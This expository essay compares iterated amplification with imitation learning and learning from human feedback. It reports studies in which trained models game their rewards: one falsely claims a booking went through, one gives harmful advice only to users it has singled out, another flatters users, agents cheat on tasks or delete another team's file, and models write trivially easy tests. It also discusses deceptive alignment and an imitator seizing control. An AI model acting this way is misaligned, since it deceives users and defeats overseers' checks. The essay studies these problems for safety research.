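# Iterated amplification compared with imitation and reward-based learning

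## Where the signal for training an AI comes from

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no single person could do or check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the system being trained. The system then learns from their joint answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved system. Three older methods train a system by having it copy what people do, rewarding it for output that people approve of, or having it infer from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. All four methods provide a training signal that defines what counts as doing well.

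A *policy* is the rule a system acts by. It assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, as a chatbot does with its possible replies to a question. In *supervised learning*, the system sees examples with the correct answers attached and adjusts itself to reproduce those answers. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs this way, using labelled photographs. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, receives a number for what it did, and shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. A Go program can improve this way by receiving a point for each game it wins. A *training signal* is the feedback on how well the system did, such as the label on a photograph or the point for a won game.

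Reinforcement learning has a compact mathematical form. Write $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action the policy $\pi$ picks there. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each action in its situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a factor between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. For a chatbot that answers a single maths problem, $T$ is 1 and the sum is a single reward. The formula takes $R$ as given, but in practice "the training signal has to come from somewhere", as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) puts it.

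A commercial chatbot learns from several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model by supervised learning on ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of rewards, based on whether the answers are correct and whether users like them, among other things.

### Three sources of signal

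Christiano and colleagues sorted training problems by where the signal comes from and by the kind of learning, with an example for each combination.

| Training signal | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

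An algorithmic signal comes from a program, such as one that counts the score in Go or checks that a list of numbers is in order. A human signal comes from a person who either does the task or judges an attempt at it. Nobody has a formula for good driving, which is why the table uses quotation marks, but a passenger can tell a good driver from a bad one. The last column holds tasks *beyond human scale*, meaning that no single person can perform them or take in enough of the relevant information to judge someone else's attempt. Besides transit, Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network.

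In 2018 most practical work used either supervised learning from human labels or reinforcement learning from a scripted reward. Researchers had begun to explore reinforcement learning from human signals, but they had no general method for tasks that people cannot judge reliably. A country's growth over several years reveals something about its economic policy, but feedback this slow provides far fewer trials than a learning system needs. Christiano and colleagues' main example is comparing two designs for a public transit system. A system that learned to imitate human judgements would inherit their mistakes, and one that learned from how transit systems performed would wait ten years for each new data point.

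Automatic checking has improved a lot since then. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn mathematics and programming by comparing answers with known solutions or running code against tests, so nobody has to read each attempt. Creative writing, open-ended questions and long agent tasks often can't be checked this way. For these, developers use models that predict human ratings or language models that act as judges, and the resulting scores only approximate what people want.

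The right-hand column is still mostly empty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors in judgement. A task must meet both conditions, so labelling pictures of buses doesn't qualify. It is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture one of a bus, but people label them reliably. Judging whether a body of overlapping experiments shows that a new AI system is safe to release does qualify. Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress on training systems to answer questions of that sort, despite considerable effort.

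### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

When developers can't get the training signal they want, they usually use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, which is too complicated to measure. Satisfaction seems a fair proxy because a product that satisfies people probably does them some good. But a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize satisfaction ratings gets the same reward whether it raises them by serving people better, by keeping up fraudulent appearances, or by manipulating users into giving high marks.

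This is an example of Goodhart's law. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* quotes Strathern's (1997) wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The corresponding failure in reinforcement learning is *reward hacking*, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as achieving a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it.

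A formal version came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take a true reward and a proxy, and let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

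A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward it stands for. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot must settle on a fixed set of rooms.

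That safety disappears if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 each expects a reward of 1.2, and the owner gets 1.2 clean rooms on average. A robot that reliably cleans the attic and the kitchen earns a reward of only 1, but the owner gets 2 clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This definition is strict, because a pair counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, whether or not training would ever find that change.

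A model trained on user satisfaction can learn to deceive or harm users to get better ratings, at least when the users are simulated. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book something for a user and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify those users from background information and give them harmful advice, while treating everyone else properly.

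Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This could stop the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of booking at all. The experimenters had written the simulated users so that bad behaviour would earn reward, so the study is evidence about what training does with a flawed signal, but it doesn't show how many real users would send one.

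On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from user ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Christiano and colleagues had described the same gap between proxy and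 goal seven years earlier.

How often current systems hack their rewards depends heavily on the model and the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Harder tasks lead to more of this behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite a rate of 45% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Developers can evidently greatly reduce the rate when they know what cheating looks like, but they may not know this for tasks beyond human scale.

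### Narrow and broad training

The more freedom a system has in pursuing a flawed proxy, the more damage the proxy does. Training methods range from narrow ones, which leave the system little freedom, to broad ones, which leave it much more.

At the broad end, people evaluate only outcomes. A broad method for the transit task would let the system propose designs and reward it much later, according to how satisfied the city's residents were. Another would have the system infer people's deep and long-term values from their behaviour and choose the design that best served those values. Both methods could produce a design that no planner would have thought of, but they depend on a correct account of everything people care about. In practice the system optimises an approximation, which can be almost right and still have a disastrous optimum.

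Narrow methods tie the system to what people already do. The system might imitate a planner, or receive a reward for each step that a planner finds reasonable, before anyone sees the outcome. It might also infer only the planner's immediate aims from their behaviour, such as getting a sound estimate of passenger numbers. Because the system stays within the range of human conduct, it is less likely to pursue the wrong thing, though some risk remains. Staying within that range also keeps it near human ability.

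Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured both sides of this trade in small experiments. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the immediate reward plus everything that follows from it. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\left[r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right]$$

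The term $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the experimenters graded with those tests. The model earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them but failed a separate set of good tests. With the same rewards and the narrow method, its code scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones.

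This protection removes the incentive for schemes that need several steps, but a model could still cheat within one step, for instance by writing code that merely lists the expected answers. The protection can also rule out good actions. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo baffled top players with move 37 of the second game, which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of that move would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to reach, though they argue that it can still exceed human performance and do better than plain imitation.

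Systems trained by broad methods can surpass people but may pursue the wrong goal, while narrow methods are safer but limit how capable a system can become. Can a system learn by narrow methods alone and still surpass the people who train it?

Supporters of imitation would train a system to copy human behaviour as faithfully as possible, then gain an advantage by running many copies faster than a person can work. Supporters of human feedback point out that people can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, so a system that learns from their judgements can outperform their demonstrations. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer the goal behind a person's behaviour, which a system might then pursue more competently than the person did. Christiano and colleagues would keep the training narrow and strengthen the trainer by letting a person split the task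 and give the parts to copies of the system.

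## The case for copying human behaviour

Copying people is the most direct way to keep a system within the range of human behaviour. A person performs the task while a computer records each situation and the person's action, and the system learns to predict those actions. The simplest version, *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning with the person's action as the correct answer.

Suppose a person, the *demonstrator*, performs a task of $T$ steps $n$ times. In demonstration $i$ they face situation $s_t^i$ at step $t$ and take action $a_t^i$. Behavioural cloning searches the set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can represent for

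$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

Here $\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to what the person did. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the formula selects the policy most likely to have taken all the recorded actions. For example, a policy that gives two recorded actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 would match both with probability 0.4. The formula contains no reward, so nobody has to define good driving as long as someone can demonstrate it.

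Supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a language model on ideal replies, uses the same formula. The situation is the user's question plus the reply so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning as behavioural cloning whether people or a stronger model wrote the replies. The first and longest stage of training a language model, predicting the next token of existing text, has the same objective, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Imitation is also common outside language models. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that translation systems copy translators and object recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures.

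### The safety argument

In Christiano's *Against mimicry*, the simplest safe-looking AI is a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and does it. It appeals because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A reinforcement learner can earn reward through a scheme its designer never thought of, such as lying about a booking to get a better rating. If the copycat takes an action that no person would take, it has predicted wrongly.

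In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would let everyone die. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. People may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, and history offers little evidence of what they would do if they could. An imitator with human abilities would face the same obstacles. But supporters of imitation also hope to run many copies at high speed, and such a group could do things that no demonstrator could. The group's safety would depend mainly on the second premise, about what people want. That premise seems sound when it comes to human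 extinction, but people regularly commit fraud and abuse power, and a faithful copy might too.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) gave a more formal version in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for an imitator that can hand decisions back to its demonstrator. They proved that there is a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout. The imitator starts out knowing nothing, but its requests for help quickly become rare.

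Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could be catastrophic. In one, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". Because learning systems tend to prefer simple explanations, an imitator might conclude that its demonstrator was acting optimally and do the same, which for many goals could involve seizing control of everything useful. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever behaved like that. Even people who agonise over a paper for hours don't take over the world to make sure the paper is good, so the human data rule out the explanation that the demonstrator was acting optimally.

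This reply works for a learner that has fitted its data well. It works less well in the middle of training, when a neural network might have learned to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning. It is also little help in situations unlike any in the recordings, where several explanations of the same data can lead to different actions.

Another of the six adapts an argument by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) about *deceptive alignment*. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A part of the network with its own goal might imitate people perfectly during training so that the adjustments don't change that goal, then pursue it once the system is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to believe in a world that continues after its computation ends, since nothing it does in training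 depends on such a world. They also argue that the network must contain another part that works out what a human would do. The part with its own goal only approves the result, which doesn't improve the imitation, so training should turn it into something more useful or replace it with a constant.

The first reply looks weak for language models, because the text they learn from includes descriptions of how people train and use language models. The second is better, since it doesn't depend on what the scheming part believes. But Cohen and Hutter don't consider it conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the network uses the same parameters to predict humans and to scheme, training can't easily remove the scheming without disturbing the predictions, though they expect training to remove it gradually.

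The argument also covers fewer systems than it might seem to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learners tied to an imitator. During training with rewards, developers penalise the model if its probabilities move too far from those of the text predictor it started as. The paper concludes that developers can't rely on this tie to prevent bad behaviour. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learners that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk.

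### Compounding error and DAgger

Cohen and Hutter assume that the imitation is good. A policy can predict a person's actions almost perfectly and still perform badly, because its own actions determine which situations it faces next. For example, a system that learned to drive by copying a careful driver has only seen a car in the middle of the lane. One small steering error takes it towards the edge, where it has no examples to follow, so it is more likely to make another error.

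Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average error rate per step in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost, where each step costs at most 1, and write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy. Then

$$C(\hat{\pi})\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected number of extra mistakes can reach $100^2\times 0.001=10$, compared with $100\times 0.001=0.1$ if errors did not compound.

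The worst case occurs when all the learner's risk of error falls on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of going wrong at the start. If the learner never recovers, it makes 100 mistakes in each such run, or an average of 10 across all runs. If the risk is the same at every step, the average is about 5. The learner does better on tasks that allow recovery, but the $T^2$ in the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

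More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller on a human expert's demonstrations to steer a kart in a racing game. The track floated in space, and the controller kept falling off. Training on more of the expert's laps made no difference, because they were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right against obstacles because the expert had never been in that position.

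Their solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts by training a policy to copy the expert's runs. That policy then plays the game, and the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached. The learner adds these answers to its data, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The improvement depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $\varepsilon$ now measures errors in the situations that the learner itself meets, the bound becomes

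$$C(\hat{\pi})\le C(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

In the example with 100 steps, if the expert could undo any mistake at a total cost of 1, the learner's expected extra cost would be at most 0.1. If recovery costs 5, the bound is 0.5. If a mistake is irreversible, like driving off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 10. DAgger also requires an expert who will answer questions about thousands of situations, including some that a competent person would never get into.

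### On-policy distillation

For language models, a second model can do the expert's tiring job. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) credits DAgger as an inspiration and compares these methods and reinforcement learning to ways of learning chess. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each move the novice makes.

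The grade compares the two models' probabilities. In each situation $s$ that the student reaches, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the student. This quantity, the *reverse KL divergence*, is zero when the models agree and grows when the student favours tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. In one example, a student answered a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic and forgot that ice melts. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases where the reasoning went astray. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from them.

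This detailed feedback can save a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the developers of the Qwen3 models. A small model trained by ordinary distillation scored 55.0% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. Adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours.

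Thinking Machines Lab calls the signal "unhackable" because a good score always means that the teacher would probably have written something similar. The score matches the developer's goal only if that goal is for the student to behave like the teacher. A student that copies a deceptive teacher becomes deceptive too. The safety argument for imitation concerns copies of people, but developers often use teachers they have trained with reinforcement learning.

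### When the quadratic penalty disappears

DAgger and its descendants might seem to show that plain cloning is hopeless for long tasks. But language models write thousands of tokens in a row without falling apart, though they learned largely by cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions in which the penalty for length disappears. If the learner maximises log-probability and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

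$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat{\pi})\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is how much less reward the learner earns than the expert. $R$ is the maximum reward for one run, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the loss is at most about 0.14, however many steps the task has. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and so does the limit on the loss, but only linearly.

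Ross and Bagnell started from an error rate per step and assumed the worst after each mistake. Foster and colleagues looked at the chance that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a whole run. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. Maximising the log-probability of the expert's actions keeps this chance low without an extra factor for the length of the run.

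The result holds only if the set $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, so that the learner can copy the expert exactly, and if the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert's actions vary at random and every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and in the worst case DAgger-style corrections don't help.

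Zhang and colleagues tested the condition that the learner can copy the expert exactly. They improved small language models with reinforcement learning, then trained the original models to imitate these experts. Learner and expert had the same design, so an exact copy was possible. Plain fine-tuning matched the expert on mathematics problems, and on-policy distillation gave no further improvement. When the demonstrations came from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the fine-tuned models fell well short of it. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that a learner's inability to represent the expert may be a more basic cause of compounding error than a shortage of data.

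Noisy demonstrations also make imitation harder. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who sometimes acts at random and a learner that should do as well as the expert would without these lapses. If the expert has a 5% chance of lapsing at each step, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no lapse. The number of demonstrations needed to learn from fixed recordings can then grow exponentially with their length. If the learner can ask the expert about situations it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially.

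Imitation is harder for robots than for language models because robots choose from a continuous range of movements instead of a list of tokens. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that a better learning procedure alone cannot prevent exponential compounding of errors in such tasks. The paper's remedies instead commit the robot to several movements at a time and change how people collect the demonstrations.

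Human demonstrators meet few of the conditions that favour imitation. They get tired, vary their methods and notice things that a robot's camera misses, and no current model can represent a person exactly. The encouraging results apply most clearly when one model copies a similar model.

### When copying is harder than doing

Christiano had a more basic objection to mimicry. Suppose a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, while it can knock them over exactly as the person does. So by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

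The cloning objective leads to the same result. Suppose the robot fails with probability $p$ and otherwise stacks slowly, apart from a tiny fixed chance $\delta$ of stacking fast by accident. Its average score per recorded trial is

$$0.95\log\delta+0.05\log p$$

The robot can't change the first term, so training pushes $p$ as close to 1 as possible. Slow stacking adds nothing to the training objective because the person never did it. On-policy distillation wouldn't help either, since a teacher that behaved like this person would assign slow stacking an even lower probability than failure.

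Zhang and colleagues have since studied the same problem mathematically and proved that cloning can fail even on single-step tasks if the expert rarely takes the actions that the learner can copy. Their guarantee for learning with an expert's feedback requires, roughly, that among the actions available to the learner, the expert is more likely to take those that lead to good results. Christiano's example doesn't meet this condition, because the expert is more likely to take the available actions that lead to failure.

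His other reservation is that a perfect imitator stops at the demonstrator's level. In Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the imitator never outperforms the expert and also reproduces the expert's quirks. A learner can still do better than its teacher by filtering out the teacher's random lapses, as in Sriraman and colleagues' work, and a fast copy can finish sooner. But neither filtering nor speed gives the learner an idea that the demonstrator could not have had. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also argues that imitation can't pass on a person's ability to keep learning.

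Christiano considers this ceiling the less serious problem, because demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. The learner then copies a person assisted by AI, who may be far more capable than the same person working alone. The other problem, the difficulty of copying, could get worse as the demonstrator becomes more capable.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's remedy is for the demonstrator to work in a way the learner can copy. For example, a person teaching the block-stacking robot would stack slowly. His *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three players: Hugh, a human; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, another AI system that acts as judge.

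Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, and Eva guesses which attempt came from whom. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but must always complete the task. Eva can tell success from failure, so she can identify Arthur whenever he fails. If the game goes well, Hugh finds a way of doing the task that Arthur can also manage, and Eva can no longer distinguish them.

For instance, Hugh might sometimes collect a star in a video game that Arthur can't learn to reach. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, and Arthur may waste effort chasing stars when he could score just as well by other means. Hugh can find out Eva's rule, either by examining it or by trial and error, and stop collecting stars. Eva then has to find another difference between them, and Hugh's behaviour becomes easier for Arthur to copy.

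Arthur is rewarded only for resembling Hugh, not for results in the world, so Hugh does all the planning towards the goal. After training, most of Arthur's actions would go ahead without a check. Occasionally, the system would pause before acting and ask Hugh what he would do, without showing him Arthur's action, and Eva would compare the two. However, Hugh needs to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, and this becomes harder as her judgements become more complex.

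Developers of language models already do something similar by choosing teachers that suit their students. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation works only if teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has something new to offer, so a higher-scoring teacher is not enough. This is only indirect support for Christiano's proposal, because he wanted a person to adapt, whereas these developers pick a suitable model to copy.

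Meeting halfway can also limit Arthur's abilities, because he learns only what he and Hugh can both do in a way that looks the same to Eva. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur doesn't learn to move at all, although each of them could cross the room alone. Christiano therefore expected the method to need a further process, in which AI assistants help Hugh, for Arthur to reach his full abilities. He was unsure how often that would work.

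## The case for rewarding what people judge to be good

Christiano's block-stacking robot fails to learn by imitation because nobody showed it how to stack slowly. But a person watching the robot can still judge that a pile that took ten seconds is better than blocks all over the floor. Judgements like this may improve a system more than demonstrations can, which is the main argument for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

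### The backflip experiment

Researchers had already trained simple systems on human ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. They were interested in tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a very non-human body. In one experiment, they taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a backflip, so the researchers watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour, Hopper could do one backflip after another, landing upright each time.

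The reward model made this practical. A reinforcement learner can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest.

The researchers also tried tasks that had a known reward, which they hid from the learner. With 700 human comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as with the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, the learner did even better with human feedback than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. The standard algorithm rarely passed another car by random exploration, but people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In another game, Q*bert, the learner never got beyond the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

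### From comparisons to a policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to train language models to summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They first collected about 65,000 comparisons by showing paid labellers two summaries of a post at a time and asking which was better. RLHF usually relies on comparisons because people give them more consistently than scores.

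The second step is to fit the reward model, which assigns a number $r(x,y)$ to an output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The *Bradley-Terry model* links these numbers to people's choices. It takes the probability that a person prefers output A to output B to be

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the *logistic function*. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

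Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the output that the labeller chose and $y_l$ the other one, it minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

If a reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 75%, its loss on that comparison is 0.29. At 25%, the loss is 1.39. The formula implies that people almost never choose the worse output when the gap in reward is large, but a labeller can still press the wrong button by mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed in 2017 that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

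The third step trains the policy $\pi$ by reinforcement learning. It starts as a copy of a model $\pi_0$, which has usually learned from demonstrations, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its average is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the same measure that on-policy distillation uses to compare student and teacher. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those that the reward model saw in training.

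The penalty weight $\beta$ determines how much reward is worth a given amount of drift. The best possible policy has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their experiments:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B higher by 1.1. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy gives B 25% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$ it gives B half the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ it almost always gives B. As $\beta$ falls, the policy goes from staying close to a model trained on demonstrations to depending almost entirely on the reward model's scores.

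### Better than the demonstrations

The summarising experiment supports the claim that training on human judgements can produce better results than training on demonstrations. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human summaries, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, the figure was still about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. Imitation training gives bad demonstrations the same weight as good ones, and it penalises an invented fact no more than an odd choice of synonym.

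The human-written summaries were not a high standard, though. Reddit users wrote them to sum up their own posts, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect a comparable set of high-quality demonstrations. RLHF clearly beat imitation of ordinary summaries, but the experiment did not test whether it would beat imitation of excellent summaries bought with the same money. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

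### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and a policy that trains against it for long enough learns to exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of penalty weights and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

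Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect precisely. Human judgements cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

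Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues tried reinforcement learning and also *best-of-$n$ sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks one. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and $b$ sets how soon over-optimisation lowers it. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the reply with the highest proxy score is selected from about 1,400. With 60,000 replies, the gold score falls to 1.16, although the selected reply has a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and its predictions held for up to 60,000.

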